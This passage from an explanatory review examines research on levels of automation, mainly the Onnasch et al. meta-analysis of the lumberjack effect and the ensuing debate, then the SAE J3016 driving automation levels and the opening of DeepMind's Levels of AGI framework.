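The experiments on intermediate levels were small and used different tasks, so nobody could tell whether their results differed because of the automation, the task or chance. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments. Wickens had helped develop the four-stage model.

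The 2014 meta-analysis tested the "lumberjack effect", the hypothesis that more automation helps people more while it works and hurts them more when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The earlier experiments were based on a competing hypothesis, that an intermediate level of automation would provide most of the benefit with little of the harm. If the lumberjack effect holds for every increase in automation, a designer can't get more of the benefit without accepting more of the harm.

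### Ranking by degree of automation

Onnasch and colleagues used degree of automation to put conditions from aviation, process control and other fields in a single order. This measure combines the stages of the four-stage model with the levels within each stage. Manual work has rank 0. Other things being equal, a system counts as more automated if it has a higher level, a later stage, or both.

Systems that help a doctor can illustrate the rules:

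| System A | System B | Which is more automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists possible diagnoses | Gives a single diagnosis | B, because its level is higher |
| Gives a single diagnosis | Gives a single diagnosis and chooses the treatment | B, because it reaches a later stage |
| Lists possible diagnoses | Gives a single diagnosis and chooses the treatment | B, for both reasons |
| Gives a single diagnosis and leaves the treatment to the doctor | Leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and lists possible treatments | The rules give no answer |

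In the last pair, A has the higher level and B the later stage. To rank them, a researcher would have to know how many levels equal one stage, and an ordinal scale doesn't define that. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison, so Onnasch and colleagues lost no data to this problem. But a hospital choosing between those two systems couldn't use the results to tell which is riskier.

### Turning experiments into correlations

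Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by each outcome. Two conditions tied on an outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

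Take an experiment with manual control, low automation and high automation, in which people do equally well with both kinds of automation and significantly worse by hand. It has three pairs of conditions. In two of them, manual against low and manual against high, the more automated condition has the better result. The third pair is tied. To correct for ties, tau divides the agreeing pairs minus the disagreeing pairs by the square root of a product. The product is the number of pairs that differ in automation (3) times the number that differ in outcome (2):

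tau = (2 − 0) ÷ √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.816

The same value would result if only high automation improved on manual control. A designer would want to know which case occurred, because in the first, high automation is no better than low.

Tau also doesn't reflect the size of a difference. An experiment with two conditions can only score 1, 0 or −1, so a barely significant result, like those from Hancock's twelve pilots, scores 1 or −1, and one that falls just short of significance scores 0.

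The method is particularly weak for testing intermediate levels. If people do best with low automation and equally badly with manual control and high automation, then of the three pairs of levels, one agrees with the order of automation, one disagrees and one is tied. Tau is therefore 0, the same as in an experiment where automation made no difference.

### The pooled results

Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome, giving every experiment equal weight. They then used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference from zero only in the predicted direction. A negative tau for workload means that workload fell as automation increased.

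| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau | Positive, near zero, negative | *t* | Published *p* | *p* recalculated from *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | 12, 3, 1 | 4.027 | .0005 | under .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | 1, 3, 5 | −2.176 | .031 | .031 |
| Workload | 12 | −.242 | 2, 4, 6 | −1.284 | .056 | .113 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | 2, 4, 5 | −1.809 | .049 | .050 |

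The result for routine performance is the most secure. The result for return-to-manual performance comes from only nine experiments, and a two-tailed test would give a *p* of about .06. But tau was higher for routine performance than for return-to-manual performance in every experiment that measured both, except one in which both were zero. That consistency supports the lumberjack effect better than the average does.

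The critical values in the published table are too lenient because they are all for a 10 percent significance threshold rather than 5 percent. For workload, with 12 experiments, the table lists a one-tailed critical *t* of 1.363, but the 5 percent value is 1.796. The results for routine and return-to-manual performance are still significant at 5 percent. Situation awareness falls just short, with a *t* of 1.809 against a required 1.812.

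The effect on workload is not significant at either threshold, and its published *p* is half of what its *t* implies. The most likely explanation is that someone halved a two-tailed value twice. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't establish that higher degrees of automation reduce workload, although its abstract reports a "similar but weaker" benefit for workload than for routine performance.

There may also be an error in the other direction. One of the two experiments listed with rising workload is Endsley and Kaber's test of ten levels, with a tau of .804. But their students reported lower workload when the computer did or shared the selecting, which happens mostly at the higher levels. If that value has the wrong sign, the correct average is about −.38, which is significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence on workload therefore depends heavily on the coding of this one experiment.

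The measure of situation awareness combined direct tests with errors that suggested a lack of awareness, such as following wrong advice without noticing it was wrong. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that lost awareness explains why people cope badly with failures, but coping badly with a failure was part of how they measured awareness.

A designer also can't work out from the correlations how much automation to use. Onnasch and colleagues wrote that the decision should weigh the benefits of reliable automation against the loss from a failure multiplied by its probability. Tau gives the direction of a relationship, but that calculation needs amounts, such as seconds saved in routine work and seconds lost after a failure.

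### The boundary between analysis and action selection

Onnasch and colleagues pooled the experiments, then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger or weaker. They found no pattern for the participants' experience, the number of tasks or the design of the displays. The trade-off did seem to depend on whether the automation only gathered and analyzed information or also selected actions. Across the six experiments that included both kinds of automation, they reported a mean tau of .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance.

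They explained the second value with the finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given. An operator who chooses her own actions should therefore know more about the state of the system when she has to take over. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failures is a serious concern.

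Little evidence supports this boundary. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, with values of −.816 and −1, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, with Onnasch as a co-author. The other seven experiments with such data average about −.17. The value of .68 for routine performance also seems slightly wrong, because the six published taus average .74.

Endsley and Kaber's results suggest a different boundary. Their students recovered worse when they had no part in carrying out the actions, and who had selected the actions mattered less. Each boundary could hold for different tasks, but two experiments from one laboratory are not enough to establish the first as a general rule.

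Onnasch and colleagues also concluded that there is no intermediate degree below which automation brings benefits without costs. Their method doesn't support a conclusion this strong. An average tau can show that performance after failures tends to fall as automation rises, but it can't distinguish a steady decline from a single drop at the boundary. Tau could also be close to zero for an experiment in which an intermediate condition did best.

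### The exchange in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making

David Kaber, who had helped design the ten-level experiment, started a debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2017. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who replied to him, he was concerned that individual experiments showed inconsistent trends. He doubted that models of human information processing describe what operators do in complex systems, and wanted researchers to consider teamwork and trust as well. But he thought levels were useful and that researchers should keep them until they had something better.

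Kaber proposed making the model more detailed, while Wickens also wanted to simplify parts of it. Degree of automation simplifies the model by combining four separate scales into one ranking. This made the meta-analysis possible, but it leaves out how the work is divided within each condition, which the earlier experiments suggested was important.

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, rejected both remedies. They doubted that anyone could ever collect enough human performance data to predict how people would work with a new design. Harold Price had written in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the experiments had used sound methods, so the fault probably lay in the concept of levels.

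#### The missing professionals

They also objected to the people in the meta-analysis. Students had taken part in 14 of the 18 experiments. The other four gave these values:

| Participants and task | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones, without expertise in the task | −.816 | not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel supervising several drones | 0 | not measured | 0 |
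| Air traffic controllers using a decision aid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft | 1 | not measured | not measured |

The four studies average about .05 for routine performance, compared with .66 for the other twelve that measured it. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that removing the four would presumably make the model better at predicting results for laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They accepted using the model for simple work but criticized Onnasch and colleagues for not warning designers of complex systems.

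This is a good reason not to apply the averages to a control room. It is weaker evidence that the lumberjack effect is absent there, because only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured what happened after the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues reported that expertise did not affect the trade-off, but with so few professionals they could have detected only a very large difference.

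#### Airlines and drilling engineers

Jamieson and Skraaning also cited the experience of airlines that had used a fixed hierarchy of levels in training and in service, then dropped it and let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation. Their account comes from a 2013 report by Abbott, McKenney and Railsback for a working group on flight-deck automation.

For example, one pilot might fly by hand while following the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and leave the speed to the automatic throttle. Another might engage the autopilot and set the thrust herself. Neither arrangement is clearly more automated than the other, and Onnasch and colleagues' rules would not rank them.

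Engineers who automate oil drilling came to a similar view. At a workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger said that his technical group had studied the 1978 scale and Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the audience found the concept of levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was there, asked him to confirm what he had heard, and Chapman answered that levels were an abstraction not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

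In these cases, practitioners had trouble describing complex equipment with a single level, but neither the airlines nor the drilling engineers measured whether people recover worse from failures when more is automated. An airline could drop the hierarchy from its training manual and still find that pilots who rely on the autopilot are slow to notice when it disconnects.

Kaber offered the SAE standard for driving automation, which engineers and regulators had adopted, as a counterexample. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the standard was a negotiated simplification that leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, and that it was too early to know whether it would succeed on the road.

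#### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who had criticized the 1978 table some years earlier, used the exchange to argue for replacing levels with an analysis of interdependence, meaning how the people and machines doing a job rely on each other. In their approach, which they call coactive design, a designer breaks the job into small activities and asks who could do each one and who could help. The answers determine what each party needs to see and predict about the other's work, and how it can influence that work.

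In the case of the undersea arm, for example, the computer can calculate how to close the gripper on a lifting ring, but only the operator can recognise that the ring has corroded. The computer therefore needs to show where it will grip before it moves, and the operator needs a way to mark the ring as unsafe. A level of automation would specify who approves the grip, but not these two requirements.

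Coactive design gives designers more guidance about what to build than a level does. But like the Defense Science Board's alternative, it doesn't predict how well people will perform with the resulting system, so a team would still have to build the system and test it with operators. Jamieson and Skraaning's main complaint was that levels predict performance poorly.

### Experiments in nuclear control rooms

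Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four earlier studies from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. All four used simulated nuclear or process plants, and two were exploratory.

In the 2009 exploratory study, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50 percent power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched 144 cases for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop, such as poor performance or lost situation awareness. They narrowed these to 17 probable events, which experts then examined. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm was absent. But the study had no group working with less automation, so it couldn't show whether the degree of automation mattered.

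The other exploratory study, from 1998, exposed a problem with assigning levels. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by counting and timing the actions of controllers, protection systems and automatic programs. None of their formulas matched the experts' judgment, and they could justify almost any classification by changing the formula.

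#### The two procedure experiments

The two controlled experiments, both from 2002, tested the automation of operating procedures, the written steps a crew follows to run or test equipment. In the first, in France, people completed routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, *F*(2, 10) = 6.80, *p* < .014. The degree of automation had no measurable effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload.

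According to one slide, the participants were mostly engineers, but a summary table lists them as licensed operators. They worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system. Ten error degrees of freedom would fit six people each working under three conditions. With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large effect on failure performance.

In the second experiment, licensed operators used a manual version of the procedures and three versions with increasing automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reported these results:

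| Measure | Result as automation increased | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Response time and task performance | No significant effect | none given |
| Workload | No significant effect | none given |
| Situation awareness | Improved | *F*(3, 63) = 2.68, *p* = .05, effect size .30 |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty | More difficulty | *F*(3, 63) = 5.12, *p* < .01, effect size .20 |

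The improvement in situation awareness contradicts the lumberjack effect, but it is less certain than it appears in the table. The *F* of 2.68 is slightly below the value of about 2.75 needed for significance at the 5 percent level with these degrees of freedom. The effect size of .30 comes from a separate test for a straight-line trend across the four versions, while the overall *F* corresponds to an effect size of only about .11.

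The operators' ratings, which had the stronger overall result, were consistent with the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged this on the slide but gave more weight to the performance measures.

### The dispute over the nuclear results

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) continued the argument in the journal *Human Factors* with *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They reported an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and failure performance did not appear. The design and results match those of the second procedure experiment, so the two reports should probably count as one piece of evidence.

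Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested a failure in the plant instead of a failure in the automation. The automated system guided operators through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure trials, a valve didn't close, but the guidance kept working. More help from a working aid could well make a stuck valve easier to deal with. A test of the lumberjack effect would need the guidance itself to disappear, recommend a wrong step or fail to report the valve.

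This criticism is convincing, because the effect is about losing help that people have come to depend on. In their 2018 summary, Jamieson and Skraaning themselves entered the experiment's performance result under routine performance and left the return-to-manual column blank. According to Wickens and colleagues, the 2020 article treated performance with the stuck valve as failure performance and stated that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Without one, the experiment couldn't show a trade-off between routine and failure performance.

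Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness, for which operators judged how important various plant readings were at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure could partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, though that knowledge alone wouldn't explain why the same operators scored higher with more automation.

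They thought the operators' ratings deserved more weight because the operators were asked directly about being out of the loop. They also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference in failure performance. A non-significant result from a small sample is compatible with either no effect or a moderate effect that went undetected. A Bayesian analysis could help by comparing how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit an effect of a stated size.

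The objection about sample size also applies to the meta-analysis. Onnasch and colleagues recorded every non-significant difference as a tie, so they may have missed real effects in small experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and remained sceptical about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues called it an open question whether the effect occurs in real control rooms, and they asked for more experiments like the Halden ones. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence. The nuclear experiment shows that more automation need not harm experts when a plant component fails, but it does not show what happens when the automation itself fails.

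In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy of automation failures. With a shared taxonomy, experimenters could at least state beforehand whether they were testing a broken valve, a missing aid or wrong advice.

### Later tests with low and high automation

A laboratory at the University of Western Australia has since tested the trade-off with larger groups of students. In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2019), students tracked nearby vessels in a simulated submarine task. Low automation helped them gather and analyse information, and high automation recommended decisions, so the two levels fell on either side of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues had proposed. Late in the task, the automation either switched off or gave wrong advice.

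High automation gave students better routine performance and lower workload than low automation. It caused no additional loss of situation awareness, and the students recovered about as well when it failed as when low automation failed. These results support the benefits that the lumberjack model predicts for high automation, but not the predicted harm to situation awareness and recovery, even though the participants were students in a laboratory, where the model should work best.

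Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a drawback in another task. They gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task, 102 with a lower degree of automation and 102 with a higher degree. The lower degree highlighted all pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to work out which pairs would come too close. The higher degree resolved conflicts by itself by instructing one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. In both groups, the automation missed 6 of 30 conflicts without warning.

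Students using the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, a moderate effect, but they did not miss significantly more of these conflicts. Their workload was slightly but not significantly lower. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness.

Part of the delay may reflect caution. Students with the lower degree of automation raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely, so they may have intervened sooner because they acted on weaker evidence. They were also already checking pairs of aircraft throughout the task, while students with the higher degree first had to notice that a conflict needed their attention. The resulting delay is a practical drawback of automating action, but it doesn't show that students with the higher degree understood the traffic less well.

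The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. When a student's workload or fatigue rose above her own average, she was less likely to resolve the next missed conflict. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that high automation harms recovery by leaving people with too little to do. Recovery was better when trust rose, whereas an earlier study by the same group had linked rising trust to slower recovery. Griffiths and colleagues found no evidence that the degree of automation changed any of these relationships, and they called for tests with experts in realistic simulators.

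Other researchers have asked whether changing the degree of automation during a task can avoid the trade-off. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. She reported moderate improvements in task performance (effect size about .35) and safety measures, including recovery from failures (about .30), and a larger reduction in workload (about .50). She concluded that adaptive automation can reduce the harm that Onnasch and colleagues found.

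Her results are weak evidence for that conclusion. Johnson treated manual control and fixed automation as the same kind of comparison, so some of the improvement may come simply from having automation. The effect sizes are approximate, and the three confidence intervals all extend exactly .25 on either side, which is unlikely for outcomes measured in different sets of studies. She also found only two studies that tested people's manual performance afterwards. One showed no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

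## The SAE J3016 driving automation levels

SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0, which has no automation, to Level 5, in which the system can drive wherever a person could. The engineering society SAE International first issued the standard in January 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, is dated 20 September 2026.

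### The German and American levels before it

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) classified automated driving in 2012 in a study of its legal consequences. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) explains how the categories apply to real systems. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, counts as driver assistance because the driver still steers. Under partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. Under high automation, the driver can stop watching but has to take back control when the system reaches its limits and gives a warning.

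The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, published five levels in May 2013. SAE's six followed eight months later. The three scales correspond roughly as follows:

| What the driver has to do | BASt, 2012 | NHTSA, 2013 | SAE, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Driver only | 0: No automation | 0: No automation |
| Drive, with help in steering or speed | Driver assistance | 1: Function-specific automation | 1: Driver assistance |
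| Watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed | Partial automation | 2: Combined function automation | 2: Partial automation |
| Take over when the system asks | High automation | 3: Limited self-driving | 3: Conditional automation |
| Nothing, under certain conditions | Full automation | 4: Full self-driving | 4: High automation |
| Nothing, under any conditions | No category | 4: Full self-driving | 5: Full automation |

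"High automation" means different things in the German BASt scale and the SAE scale. BASt's definition requires the driver to be ready to take over, but SAE's does not.

### Which sources SAE acknowledged

The short reference list in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the previous edition, includes BASt's legal study and a later article on classifying automated driving. Tom Gasser of BASt was an author of both. The list also includes law professor Bryant Walker Smith's article on why engineers and lawyers should use the same terms for robots. It does not include Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, the four-stage model or Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy.

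One entry in J3016's reference list comes from psychology, a 1985 paper by John Michon on models of driver behaviour. Michon divided driving into planning a trip, manoeuvring in traffic and controlling the car second by second. SAE uses that division to define the "dynamic driving task", which covers manoeuvring and control but leaves out choosing a destination or route. This is a documented link to research on drivers, but SAE took a way to describe driving from Michon's paper, not a scale of automation.

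| Possible source | Evidence | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| BASt's categories | SAE cites the study | Documented |
| Michon's model of driving | SAE cites the paper | Documented, but not for the levels |
| NHTSA's 2013 levels | Similar definitions, but no entry in the 2021 list | Resemblance |
| The 1978 scale | Numbered steps from manual to automatic | Resemblance |
| The four-stage model of 2000 | Both divide a task into parts | Resemblance |

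SAE's committee may have known about the older scales even though its reference list doesn't include them. One of its stated principles was to stay consistent with earlier work where practicable, and a standard doesn't have to list everything its committee has read. The list also dates from seven years after the first edition, and it isn't evidence of what the BASt group had read. Human factors researchers had already thought about cars. According to de Winter and colleagues, Verplank predicted in 1977, a year before the ten-level table, that cars would one day steer and keep their distance automatically.

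SAE's accounts of the standard's development don't establish where its levels came from. In 2021 SAE International credited lessons from a European research project and from the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, an American research consortium. But the consortium's *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* elaborates on the SAE levels, so it can't be their source. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes a common technical vocabulary that expanded over time to recognise the human roles. The committee that wrote J3016 is also separate from the SAE subcommittee that the ALFUS group became.

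### What separates the six levels

The levels differ in who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to what happens there, who is the fallback, and under what conditions the feature works. The fallback is whoever has to deal with a failure or a situation the feature can't handle.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
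| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human user, after an alert or an evident malfunction | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | All conditions in which people can drive |

SAE uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a manufacturer designs a feature to work, such as motorways, speeds below a certain limit, or dry weather. A Level 5 car has no such restrictions beyond those that apply to human drivers, so it may still have to stop in a blizzard that nobody could drive through.

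SAE International's *J3016* (2016) gives two examples of how the fallback works. In the first, a Level 3 feature that drives in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and prompts the user to intervene. The user takes over and steers around the crash. In the second, a driverless Level 4 vehicle develops a fault in a city centre. It turns on its hazard lights, parks at the roadside and calls for help.

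In practice, the two levels are less distinct than these examples suggest. The 2021 edition includes a Level 3 case in which the user doesn't respond and the car stops in its lane. *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions* (Butcher, 2021) reports that the revision also allows some alerts to the user at Level 4. The levels differ in whether the design relies on a person to respond, so a designer can't tell them apart by checking whether the car has an alert or can stop itself.

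### Classifying a traffic-jam feature

The traffic-jam feature from the 2016 edition can be classified in five steps:

1. Does the feature steer or control the speed continuously? It does both for as long as the jam lasts, so it is at Level 1 or higher.
2. Does it do both at once? It does, so it is at Level 2 or higher.
3. Does the driver have to watch the road? The manufacturer designed the system to detect other vehicles and obstacles and respond to them without supervision, so it is at Level 3 or higher.
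4. Who is the fallback? At the crash scene the system relies on the user, so it is at Level 3.
5. Are the conditions limited? They are, but this question only separates Level 4 from Level 5, so it doesn't change the answer.

If the manufacturer instead required drivers to keep watching the road, the same cameras and software would be a Level 2 feature. If the system could always bring the car to a safe stop without relying on the user, it would be Level 4.

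A feature's level depends on the roles its designer intended, regardless of how people use it. SAE International gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control who stops watching the road. She is neglecting her role as driver, but she still has it, and the feature remains at Level 1. A test drive would therefore not be enough to establish a car's level. A Level 2 system might handle every situation the tester meets, but it would still be Level 2 because its design relies on a driver's supervision.

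Levels also apply to the feature in use, not to the car. On one trip, a driver might use the traffic-jam feature at Level 3, switch to a Level 2 feature when the traffic clears, and drive the last mile at Level 0. This avoids a problem the Defense Science Board found in military scales, which gave a single level to a whole mission.

### Roles in driving and authority over a decision

The 1978 scale ranks how much authority the computer has over a single decision, whereas J3016 assigns roles in a task that continues for as long as the car is moving. For example, suppose three cars come up behind a slow lorry while their drivers supervise. The first car proposes to overtake and waits for approval, which is level 5 on the 1978 scale. The second announces that it will overtake and does so unless the driver cancels, which is level 6. The third overtakes and then displays a message, which is level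 7. All three features are Level 2 under J3016 because the driver must supervise each of them continually.

Driving systems at different SAE levels can also have the same rank on the 1978 scale. A car could make every steering and braking decision the same way at Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, though, the driver has to watch the road in case the system misses something, while at Level 3 she can read until it alerts her. The 1978 scale doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't cover who watches between decisions or who takes over after a failure.

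J3016 also divides the work differently from the four-stage model. Adaptive cruise control is only at Level 1, but it performs all four stages for one part of driving. It measures the gap to the car in front, works out how fast the gap is closing, chooses a speed and applies the brakes. Level 2 adds steering, a second function rather than a later stage. Level 3 lets the driver stop watching the road but may leave the four-stage profile almost unchanged, since a Level 2 car may already sense the road, analyse the traffic, choose an action and carry it out.

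A J3016 level doesn't specify a test condition well enough for an experiment. Two Level 2 systems may differ in whether the driver approves lane changes, and the laboratory results suggest that such differences can affect how people perform.

### What the order of the levels means

SAE's 2014 summary described the levels as technical rather than legal and said they did not imply an order of market introduction, so a company can develop a Level 4 taxi without first selling a Level 3 car. SAE later added that a higher number doesn't mean a better or more sophisticated system. Its 2021 principles call for a document that is "descriptive and informative rather than normative". The headings of the definitions use "Level or Category", which makes the numbers look less like a ranking.

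The levels still have an order. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership's report notes that higher levels include the functions of lower ones and that each step reduces the driver's role, but the steps are uneven. At Level 2 the driver gives up one more control than at Level 1 but still has to watch the road. At Level 3 she can stop watching. Her role on a given motorway may not change between Levels 4 and 5, because they differ only in the conditions under which the system can drive.

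The levels are sometimes used for more than description. Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* notes that the US Department of Transportation used them in its federal policy on automated vehicles.

In the 2026 edition, SAE International replaced the short names of the levels with descriptions. Level 2, formerly "Partial Driving Automation", is now described as support for both steering and speed, with a driver who must supervise continually and intervene when needed. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the formal definitions, but unlike the old names, they show what the person has to do.

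The change partly answers an objection from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2021) blamed much of the public confusion about the levels on their engineering point of view. He proposed categories based on the responsibilities of the car's user.

### Why emergency braking has no level

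J3016 leaves out automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane-keeping assistance. Jamieson and Skraaning criticized the standard for this omission in response to Kaber, who had called J3016 a success. Emergency braking is highly automated at all four stages of the 2000 model, yet a car with this system and no other driving automation is at Level 0.

SAE excludes these systems because they intervene only for a moment in a dangerous situation. They don't perform part of the driving task on a sustained basis, so the driver's role stays the same. SAE gave the same reason in 2016. In the current edition, it acknowledges that the systems perform automated functions but does not class them as driving automation. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does all the driving, so avoiding crashes is one of its functions.

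The exclusion makes sense for a scale of roles, because a driver with emergency braking still has to steer, control her speed and watch the road. If emergency braking raised the car's level, she might wrongly conclude that she could do less. NHTSA's 2013 scale had no such restriction, and the agency gave electronic stability control as an example of its Level 1.

Jamieson and Skraaning's objection is stronger if people use the levels to compare how much automation cars have, or how safe they are. A Level 0 car with good emergency braking might prevent collisions that a Level 2 car without it would not. The exclusion also leaves out whether drivers become less careful because they expect the car to brake for them, which human factors researchers would want to ask. Drivers might behave differently even though their formal role is the same.

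Momentary and sustained control can be hard for a driver to tell apart. Lane-keeping assistance that nudges the wheel when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane has no level, while a system that steers continuously to keep the car in the middle is at Level 1. On a winding road, the first system might intervene every few seconds.

### What partial automation does to drivers

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 articles that compared manual driving with Level 2. The studies had 1,482 participants, and 19 of the studies took place on real roads. Vasta and Biondi expressed each difference in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

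| Outcome | Independent samples | Average difference | Result with Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 26 | 0.04 | No significant change |
| Where drivers looked | 17 | 0.51 | More looking away from the road |
| Other activities, such as texting | 10 | 0.28 | More |
| Other activities, simulators only | 3 | 0.76 | More |
| Other activities, real roads only | 7 | 0.11 | No significant change |

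The result on gaze is the most reliable. It held whether the researchers counted glances at the road, at the instrument panel or elsewhere, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to leave out studies that find no effect.

The evidence on other activities is weaker than the abstract suggests. The increase comes mainly from three simulator samples, and there are signs of publication bias. But experience with the system may matter. Vasta and Biondi describe an on-road study by Naujoks and colleagues in which drivers overall did no more of these activities at Level 2, but drivers who were used to such systems did more.

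The average for workload combines measures that gave different results. Drivers rated their workload slightly lower at Level 2, but the difference was not significant. Reaction-time tests, in which drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration while driving, suggested slightly higher workload. Slower reactions are hard to interpret because drivers may respond late when they are overloaded or when they have too little to do. Drivers rated their workload clearly lower at Level 2 (0.58) in studies that gave them a second task in both modes, but the difference almost disappeared in studies without one.

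In 2014, De Winter and colleagues reported a much larger effect on workload. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated the workload of manual driving at 43.5 on average, adaptive cruise control at 38.6 and highly automated driving at 22.7. Vasta and Biondi point out that this analysis used only ratings, drew mostly on simulators and included more highly automated systems.

Conflicting meanings of "high automation" make the comparison harder. In their introduction, Vasta and Biondi equate "highly automated driving" in the earlier paper by de Winter and colleagues with SAE Levels 4 and 5. But de Winter and colleagues described a driver who still has to take back control after a warning, which is Level 3. They also accepted any study in which the car controlled both steering and speed, which could include Level 2.

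The driving results agree only partly with the laboratory findings. Vasta and Biondi found no overall change in workload, and the pooled laboratory experiments didn't establish one either. Drivers using automation looked away from the road more, which fits the concern that automation reduces situation awareness, but gaze is only indirect evidence of what a driver knows. De Winter and colleagues reviewed more direct tests and found that drivers using adaptive cruise control or high automation could have better situation awareness than manual drivers if they were motivated or told to look for objects around them. Their awareness was worse if they turned to other tasks. This supports one explanation for the mixed laboratory results, that automation frees people's attention and its effect depends on what they do with it.

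Vasta and Biondi's analysis can't show whether Level 2 makes drivers worse at handling a failure, because they left out studies that tested only takeovers. Other meta-analyses, including one by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, cover how drivers take back control. Vasta and Biondi's analysis also can't show whether an intermediate level is better than a higher one, because it compares manual driving with Level 2.

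Level 2 requires the driver to supervise continually, yet on average drivers look at the road less when the system is on. Fitts and colleagues doubted in 1951 that people could monitor reliably, and Bainbridge later explained why monitoring is hard, but J3016 assigns drivers this role without requiring any check that they can perform it. SAE International describes J3016 as a taxonomy, not a safety standard. Koopman agrees, and in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) he warns that a car meeting only J3016's minimum requirements for Level 2 or 3 is unlikely to be acceptably safe.

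## The autonomy levels in the Levels of AGI framework

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed levels for ranking systems' progress towards AGI. They hoped these levels would be as useful for AI as the SAE levels had been for self-driving cars. Their framework has two tables, one for what a system can do and one for how independently it works.

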